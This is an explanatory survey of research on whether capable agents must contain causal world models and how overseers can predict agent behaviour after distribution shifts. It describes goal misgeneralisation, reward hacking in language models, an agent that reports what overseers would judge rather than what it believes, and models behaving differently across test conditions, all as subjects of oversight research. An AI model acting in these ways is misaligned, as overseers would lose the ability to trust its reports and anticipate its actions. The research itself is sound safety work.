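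The environment then changes, and the agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. A change can be a *local intervention*, which sets a variable to a fixed value or shifts its values by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are renaming a database column and moving a clock forward an hour. A change can also be a random choice between interventions, such as one with 60% probability and another with 40%. The theorem requires the agent's *regret*, the gap between its expected score and the best possible one, to be at most δ after every such change.

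If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine the complete causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximate causal model. Its errors grow roughly in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to keep regret low under these changes.

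The result holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances. The exceptions need a coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, when the utility depends only on the average. For safety, it matters more that the theorem covers only variables that influence the utility. If an agent's score ignores billing, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent knows anything about billing.

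### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof looks for the lotteries at which the agent changes its decision. Let p be the probability that billing fails if someone renames the column, and suppose p is 0.8. An observer offers the agent the following lottery. With probability q, someone renames the column. Otherwise, someone makes sure by hand that billing works. The agent doesn't see which of these happened, so the chance of failure is qp, and predicting failure is the better choice when qp is above one half. The agent switches at q = 0.625, and the observer can calculate p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. (If p is below one half, the observer uses a lottery in which the alternative is to break billing by hand.)

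The switching point depends on the effect of renaming the column, not on what usually followed renames in the log. If the logged renames were safe because engineers had first spoken to the billing team, an agent that learned only from the log would predict that billing will work even after an unannounced rename. It would then score 0.2 on average when it could have scored 0.8, and this regret of 0.6 would show that it lacked the causal knowledge.

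With δ = 0.1, the agent can make the wrong choice whenever the two options' expected scores differ by at most 0.1. It may therefore switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, which gives estimates of p between 0.73 and 0.89.

The observer can test whether one variable causes another by setting the first to different values and checking whether the switching point moves. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that the agent must know how the direct causes of the utility affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on upstream.

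Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens, so they must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms to judge the patients' risks well.

The theorem also implies that if the training data fit two different causal graphs, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these changes, because a low-regret agent's choices would reveal which graph is right. Training an agent to predict the next state from a confounded log therefore can't guarantee that it will be robust, however well it performs on that log.

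Agents that run migrations change their environment, which the original theorem doesn't allow. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that a robust agent must have learned the causal model even when its actions affect the environment, as when a factory robot uses tools and transforms products. Their algorithm for extracting the model can use causal facts the observer already has. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

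### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and their co-authors study an agent that stays in one environment but can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent observes the whole state. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, because their proof requires the agent to return to the same state many times. This assumption excludes irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

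A basic goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of basic goals, and its *depth* n is the length of that sequence. Goals can offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

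The extraction algorithm uses these either-or goals. Suppose a server restart fails with probability P = 0.3. Before ten restarts, the agent must press one of two buttons. It succeeds with the left button if at most k restarts fail, and with the right button if more than k fail. Pressing a button doesn't affect the restarts, so the agent should choose the one more likely to succeed. For k = 2, the chance of at most two failures is 38%, so it should press the right button. For k = 3, the chance of at most three failures is 65%, so it should press the left one. The switch comes at k = 3, the median number of failures, so the observer estimates P as 3/10.

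In general, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can obtain an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten restarts correspond to a depth of 21, because each restart takes two steps, reaching the right state and then seeing the outcome, and pressing the button adds one more. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.0145 at depth 2,001. Greater depth can also compensate for frequent failure. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs about ten times the depth of a perfect agent to give the same bound.

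Agents that care only about the next step are different. The researchers prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. To choose the better of two actions, it only has to know which one is better, and if all actions work equally well, any choice is perfect whether they succeed 1% or 99% of the time. An agent whose only goal is to make the terminal print "migration complete" could therefore succeed without a world model. (This concerns what the agent wants. A model trained to predict the next state does have to get the probabilities right.)

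To test the extraction, the researchers used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps and queried them with a simpler version of the algorithm. At the greatest depth tested, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the extraction still worked well on average.

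However, each of these agents had learned an explicit transition model and used it to plan. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from the agent's choices alone. It doesn't test whether agents trained without a model contain one.

### Rare disasters

Suppose a command causes serious harm with probability 0.01, and a perfect agent (δ = 0) can achieve every goal up to depth 101. The error bound is then √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 100) ≈ 0.014. This is larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would be within the bound.

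The extraction procedure can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that is certain the command is always safe, because both make the same choices on the either-or goals. A depth of 101 allows 50 attempts, and the chance that all 50 are harmless is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "no harm in 50 attempts" over "some harm", and so does the agent that is certain of safety. The two agents also agree for every other value of k.

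| True probability P | Bound at depth 101 | Bound divided by P | Depth at which the bound equals P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.2 | about 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.4 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 4.5 | 1,999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 14 | 19,999 |

The bound falls below P only when n − 1 exceeds 2(1 − P)/P, so the required depth is roughly twice the average number of attempts before the harm occurs. Richens and colleagues point out that any agent with a limited depth or a failure rate above zero may not need to learn some rare transitions. A very capable agent can therefore still be badly wrong about rare disasters.

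The problem is worse when a performance bound permits some failures, because an agent can then meet the bound while ignoring a rare danger. Suppose a shortcut ruins the goal 1% of the time and a slower route never does. An agent that always takes the shortcut still has 99% of the best possible success rate, so it meets the bound whenever δ, the permitted shortfall, is at least 0.01.

Developers can partly correct this by changing how they score the agent. The goals in the 2025 theorem are either met or not, but Richens and Everitt's theorem allows any utility function. In the billing forecasts, an agent that treats a 1% chance of failure as zero loses at most 0.01 points in the lotteries described above. If the penalty for missing a failure is 100 times the penalty for a false alarm, the same mistake can lose a full point. An agent with low regret on that score would have to represent the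 1% chance of failure.

### New environments require more knowledge than new goals

Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Their argument concerns variables that change within the same time step. In the earlier example of a server's load and the gauge that displays it, the transition function gives the probability of every combination of load and reading after each action. Those probabilities are all a planner needs to pursue any goal on that server, but they generally don't determine whether the load causes the reading or the reading causes the load.

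The direction of causation matters when someone changes a variable from outside. For instance, the load drives a gauge's reading, so fitting a faulty gauge changes the reading but not the load. An agent that has the direction backwards will expect the load to change too. Comparing data from several environments, as invariance methods do, can reveal the correct direction.

By the 2025 theorem, an agent's success at hundreds of different goals on a test server could be good evidence that it has learned how that server responds to its actions. The same success would be much weaker evidence that the agent can predict what will happen on a live server where some mechanisms differ.

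### Average performance, randomness and hidden states

No real agent does well at every goal in such a large family. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the number of test goals in the 2025 proof grows in proportion to the product of the number of attempts, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. With 50 attempts, 5 actions and 20 states, that is on the order of 100,000 goals, and a company's servers have far more than 20 states.

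Nayebi replaces the worst-case requirement with a limit on the agent's average regret, and allows agents that choose at random. He treats each test as a bet. If one side of a bet wins 75% of the time, an agent that picks the wrong side with probability w has a relative regret of two thirds of w. An average regret of 5% on such bets therefore means the agent picks the wrong side 7.5% of the time. Across many bets, the agent's choices are then accurate enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately. Average regret can still be low when the errors on a few transitions are large, and those transitions may be the dangerous ones.

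Nayebi proves that the recovered model covers interventions but not, in general, counterfactuals. Nayebi also drops the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. If the tests include bets where the right choice clearly differs between two histories, the agent needs a memory that distinguishes those histories to achieve low regret. It need not remember differences that the tests don't cover, just as an encoder need not keep information that its prediction targets don't require.

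A simple bet shows only which outcome an agent treats as more likely, because the agent will bet that billing fails whether the probability is 70% or 90%. To find the probability, an observer has to offer a choice between winning if billing fails and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance until the agent switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the lowest chance is 5%, so a perfect agent would make the same choices whether the chance of a billing failure was 1% or zero. Distinguishing the two requires a lottery with a chance below 1%.

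*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 proof in a similar direction, but still requires the agent to do well at every goal in the family. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that picks between the two buttons by coin flip always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about its model. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for deterministic agents, so the required family is far smaller.

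In this version, even an agent to which all states look the same must have learned the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains this odd result by noting that the goals concern the real states, which the agent can't see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After the first choice, it can act at random until it has made enough attempts. If the goals concerned only observations, the agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Developers set this second kind of goal when they reward an agent for what the terminal prints.

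Other extensions relax different assumptions. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, considers agents with limited observations. It assumes the environment can be reset, at least approximately, so that an observer can recreate a situation and question the agent again. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) adapts the proof to partial world models, which cover only certain actions in certain states.

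Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the 2025 goals are unnatural, and ask what an agent must know to maximise a single ordinary reward. In an environment with n states and m actions, mⁿ policies assign a fixed action to each state. If every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore provides exactly n log m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

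In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, specifying which action an agent takes in each state requires about 46 bits. A complete description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. Perfect performance on one task therefore reveals a little about the environment, but far less than a full world model.

### Information that the agent may never use

All these theorems concern information that an observer could work out from the agent's choices. An agent could consist of an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history. An observer could calculate from the table how often a restart fails, although no entry contains that number and the agent never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they do not claim that the agent plans with it.

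A planner that rejects harmful actions needs more than this, because it must get a forecast for a particular action before choosing. The extraction algorithm could in principle supply that forecast by querying the agent about many artificial goals, and the researchers suggest using extracted models to improve safety. But an extracted model would have the same gaps for rare events.

The extracted model can also differ from what the agent has learned. If an agent knows the probabilities but plans badly, its poor choices will lead the algorithm to poor estimates, and probing its activations might reveal more. Richens and colleagues show that the algorithm can recover the agent's own beliefs, right or wrong, if the agent acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. This could help a developer discover that an agent wrongly expects a migration to be harmless, provided the belief is strong enough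 to change its choices.

The theorems are also compatible with much of what Brooks argued. He denied that agents need explicit representations, but as Harwood and colleagues note, this leaves open whether successful agents rely on implicit ones. The result about short-sighted agents supports his position for tasks where only the immediate outcome matters.

The either-or goals also make the agent commit to a button before it sees any outcomes, which removes the main advantage of a reactive agent. In many everyday tasks, an agent may do well with little advance knowledge by trying something, looking at the result and correcting itself. It can't do this safely with a harmful action, such as a migration that breaks billing.

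## Predicting an agent's behaviour in new conditions

An overseer would like to know what an agent will do on a live system before it starts work there. The overseer may have a record of the agent's past behaviour, a copy of its world model, its written plans or its activations. Prediction is hardest after a *distribution shift*, when the conditions the agent acts in differ from those it was trained in.

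### Two agents with the same record

Suppose a company tests two agents on database migrations. Before each migration, an automatic scan shows a green badge if no code uses the old column name and a red badge otherwise. Both agents see the badge and the code, and both aim to keep billing working. The first agent's model is that billing fails when the billing code uses the old name, while the second agent's model is that billing fails when the badge is red.

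| | Badge | Code uses the old name | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test server, 300 cases | Green | No | Renames | Renames |
| Test server, 200 cases | Red | Yes | Waits | Waits |
| Live server, scan broken | Green | Yes | Waits | Renames |

The agents make the same choice in all 500 test cases, so nothing calculated from those choices can tell them apart, and adding more cases of the same two kinds wouldn't help. The second agent breaks billing on the live server. A test with a green badge and the old name still in the code would have revealed the difference, but someone would have had to think of testing that combination.

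A third agent might know exactly what breaks billing but have learned to pursue green badges for their own sake. It would have the same record and would also rename the column on the live server.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

The third agent is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues introduced the term in 2022. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes their best-known experiment, in which agents learned the video game CoinRun on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another game, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they collected every key, although they needed only half of them.

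*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous kind of shift with two numbers. Let α be the share of training levels on which the true goal and the wrong one call for different behaviour, and β the corresponding share after deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training, a training method that does not favour any of the equally successful agents may produce one with the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this failure is possible. Real training methods favour some goals over others, and an overseer might be able to learn which.

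Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict how 298 agents in simple mazes would behave in new conditions. Each agent learned to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, and most then learned to reach a second one. The researchers then placed the agents in mazes with new pairs of objects and recorded which object they reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, and scores that the researchers gave to each object predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

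The forecasting method gives every colour and shape a value, and training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose the level is 4 and all features learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, "red" already supplies 2 of the 4, and the remaining 2 is split equally, which raises "red" to 3 and "ring" to 1. Because "cross" still has a value of 2, the method predicts that the agent will prefer a black cross to a black ring, even though it trained on the ring last.

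The real agents showed both effects, with early goals persisting and getting in the way of later ones. Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one training stage, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, and all the agents had the same network design.

Language models can misgeneralise in similar ways. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models that trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and learned to choose by position instead of content. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case by training a small model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled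 A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but fell from 40% to zero on identical questions labelled B, because the model now always imitated Alice.

An overseer can sometimes spot a wrong goal by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree. The agent trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner, and the tree showed that it hadn't learned to look for the goal. Large neural networks can't be read this way.

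### What a record can rule out

Past behaviour may rule out some of an agent's possible decisions, even if it doesn't determine which one the agent will make. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how many it rules out in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. The overseer knows those results and the agent's utility, which lies between 0 and 1. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the overseer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the overseer can rule out all but one.

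Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among them, A always works and B works half the time. After training, the AI treats patients who all take another drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

Nothing changes for the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, but the record contains no information about how the other 60% would respond at the new blood pressure. The AI might therefore believe that A works for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The advantage of A over B could be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues write out two causal models that fit the record perfectly. In one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%, so the overseer can't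 rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for cases like this one, where the decision doesn't affect how often the condition occurs. Let p be the share of training cases that already had the new condition, and let r₁ and r₂ be the success rates of two decisions in those cases. The overseer can rule out the second decision exactly when

p(r₁ − r₂) > 1 − p

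If 90% of the training cases had the condition, and the two decisions had success rates of 95% and 60%, the left side is 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.315 and the right side is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent won't choose the second decision. But r₁ − r₂ can't exceed 1, so the rule can't exclude a decision if the condition occurred in half of the training cases or fewer.

The table shows how the limits for the medical AI change under weaker assumptions. The overseer could rule out B only if the lowest possible advantage of A over B were above zero, and could rule out A only if the highest were below zero.

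| What the overseer can assume | Lowest advantage of A over B | Lowest advantage of B over A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its probabilities may be off by a total of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| When a patient does well by the official measure, the AI's own goal agrees at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its goal has no known relation to the official measure | −1 | −1 |

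A value of −1 means that the record provides no information. No record provides any information if the agent learns that some part of the environment has changed but not how it changed. It can help to know more about the new environment, to have records from experiments in several environments, or to know which variables have hidden common causes.

These limits remain despite Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent's causal model can be inferred from its choices. The theorem requires choices from an agent that performs well under a wide range of shifts, and an overseer usually has a record of the agent's choices under only a few. Friedl and colleagues add that the result for imperfect goals covers only goals that stay correlated with the official measure after the shift. The CoinRun agents' goal did not stay correlated, so the result doesn't cover it.

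The overseer could also ask the agent what it expects to happen. Friedl and colleagues prove that training an agent to answer correctly doesn't guarantee honest answers. Suppose engineers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, and their own judgements are always right during training. The agent may learn either to report what it believes or to predict what the engineers would say. These answers differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineers to notice, and such code can't be in the training data. An agent that learned to predict the overseer's judgement would report that a migration is safe whenever the overseer would think so.

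### Reading plans and running simulations

An overseer who can look inside the agent has more information for predicting its behaviour. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares four agents in the box-pushing game Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by simulating moves in a learned world model. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA doesn't plan.

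The researchers trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast each agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. They also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and had the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. In one set of tests, the predictor received the agent's inner state as well as the current position and action.

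| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Effect on action forecasts | Effect on blue-square forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The simulated path it explored most | Large gain | Large gain |
| Thinker | All its simulated paths | Large gain | Large gain |
| DRC | Hidden activations | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | Last convolutional layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

With 50,000 training examples, using MuZero's plans raised the accuracy of predictions of its actions from 40% to 87%. Training gave DRC and IMPALA no incentive to represent the blue square, because it didn't affect their reward.

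Bush and colleagues found plans inside a DRC agent, and their results help to explain why its activations were less useful than an explicit plan. The agent stores routes across the board rather than a list of moves, and it is usually unclear which one the agent will follow next. The researchers trained probes to predict its actions up to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than the baseline.

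For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also ran a copy of the agent for five steps in a learned world model and gave the result to the predictor. The predictor's forecasts were even better than those based on the explicit planners' plans, because the world model was almost identical to the real game.

They then made the world models worse in three ways. They used a much smaller network, which sometimes predicted that a box would pass through a wall. They randomly cancelled a quarter of the agent's actions, which the model couldn't anticipate. They also displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position. In general, action forecasts based on explicit plans lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A planner may follow a plan even when it is wrong about the results, whereas an agent simulated in a poor model reaches strange states and behaves unusually. For the blue square,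 neither method was consistently better, because knowing the agent's moves isn't enough if the model is wrong about where they lead.

Safety usually depends on events such as a billing failure, so the mixed result matters more than the good one. The researchers also trained only one agent of each type for each worse model. The predictors were tested on new levels, but they had learned from the same agent under the same rules, so the experiment didn't test a change in how the game works.

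### Forecasting language agents

Later studies have tried similar methods on language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it navigated grids. They could decode its next move 66% of the time from its activations after reasoning, but its next five moves only 7% of the time from its activations before reasoning. Guessing all five moves would succeed 0.1% of the time.

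The researchers also decoded the positions that the agent seemed to represent for itself and the goal. About 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if those positions had been accurate. The decoded positions therefore help to explain the agent's mistakes, but they weren't the only influence on its behaviour. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. An overseer who knew only the agent's map and its assigned goal wouldn't have predicted this.

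A forecaster can also learn patterns in an agent's reasoning that a reader would miss. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained copies of a reasoning model to predict, from one of its answers, how often it would repeat that answer and how much removing each part of the question would change it. With Qwen3.5-2B, the rank correlation between forecasts and actual results was 0.74 for repetition and 0.65 for removed parts. Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning, reached 0.27 and 0.52. But in tests with another model, leaving out the reasoning hardly affected the forecasts about removed parts, with the correlation falling from 0.72 to 0.71.

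These forecasters did much worse when Levy and colleagues trained them on two sets of questions and tested them on a third. The correlations were 0.37 to 0.65 for removed parts and 0.01 to 0.24 for repetition. The forecasters improved after further training on the third set, but an overseer who needs a forecast before deployment may not have such data.

Other methods predict success without predicting particular actions. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) forecasts well before an agent's attempt ends whether it will succeed, including for unseen tasks and models. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) predicts the success rates of 100 models from the probabilities they assign to other agents' recorded steps. On a set of tool-calling tasks, its predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.65–0.69, compared with 0.48 for predictions from model size. Predicted success rates could help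 a developer choose an agent, but they don't show what the agent does when it fails.

### A model of the server is not a model of the agent

A perfect world model would tell an overseer what follows each command, but not which command the agent will choose. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make this distinction precise. They separate two predictions:

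environment model: P(future observations | history, future actions)

agent model: P(future actions | history, future observations)

For each, they define a *canonical* model, the smallest one that predicts perfectly. It treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions, so it discards all differences that don't affect those predictions.

Suppose two histories differ only in whether a manager told the agent to ask before renaming anything. The server responds to every command the same way in both, so the canonical environment model treats them as the same state. The agent's next action may depend on the instruction, so the agent model has to distinguish them. An accurate copy of the environment model may therefore lack the information needed to predict what the agent will do.

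A third kind of model, the *joint* model, predicts the actions and observations that occur when a particular agent works in a particular environment. It can be much simpler than the environment model. In an example from the paper, the environment contains a hidden bit, which one action resets at random and another holds fixed. Each observation is a noisy reading of the bit. The canonical environment model needs infinitely many states because an agent could hold the bit for any number of steps and keep gathering evidence about it. But if the agent always resets after one or two holds, the joint model needs only five states. This smaller model predicts the log perfectly, but it can't predict what happens if an update or an unfamiliar situation leads the agent to hold three or more times in a row.

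Chung and colleagues' simulations worked because they combined a model of the game with the agent's actual policy. An overseer without the policy has to learn a model of the agent from the record, and several agents may fit that record equally well. Other people and programs acting on a live system make prediction harder still. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of settings such as the board game Diplomacy. When given only one player's action, the models predicted poorly wherever the outcome also depended on the other players' actions.

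### A test before deployment

A written or decoded plan predicts an agent's behaviour only as far as it governs the agent's actions. The chess network that overrode its own solutions shows that a correct forecast inside a network may not decide the outcome. An overseer can therefore repeat the earlier test, which changes a forecast to see whether the action changes, in conditions that separate what training kept together. For the migration agent, such a test could work as follows:

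1. List facts that nearly always went together in training, such as a green badge and unused column names, and build cases in which they come apart.
2. Run each case several times without changes. Levy and colleagues ran each question ten times and kept only those with the same answer in at least seven runs, so that chance variation wouldn't look like an effect.
3. Write down what the agent's plan implies it will do, before looking at its action.
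4. Swap warnings about billing for reassuring forecasts, and the reverse, with reworded forecasts as a placebo.
5. Count how often the action follows the new forecast, and how often the agent goes ahead despite a forecast of harm.

Suppose that when the badge is red, the agent renames the column in 3 of 100 runs with the warning and 85 of 100 with the reassuring forecast, and that rewording the warning makes no difference. The forecast clearly influences the action. But suppose that when the badge is green, the agent renames the column in 60 of 100 runs even with the warning. Its plans are then a good guide to its behaviour under a red badge but a poor one under a green badge, which is the case that matters on the live server.

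The test is harder to interpret when the plan is decoded from activations, because an edit that has no effect may mean either that the agent ignores the plan or that the researchers edited the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues found that replacing activations in a single layer at the positions they had decoded didn't change the model's moves, but replacing them across all layers at certain other positions did.

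Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent does nothing harmful in 300 independent runs, its true rate of harm in those conditions could still be about 1%. An overseer can't test every combination of conditions, or a change that nobody thought of. By Bellot and colleagues' theorem, past behaviour alone can't rule out anything the agent might do when the change is unspecified.

Finally, the agent may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose answers depend on the year given with each question. Training it on questions from 2025 improved its answers to those questions, but it still did badly on questions from 2026 and 2027. Further training on questions from 2026 fixed its answers for that year but not for 2027. An overseer who tested the model each year on the questions available so far would have seen good results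 every time, even though the model would do badly on the next year's questions.
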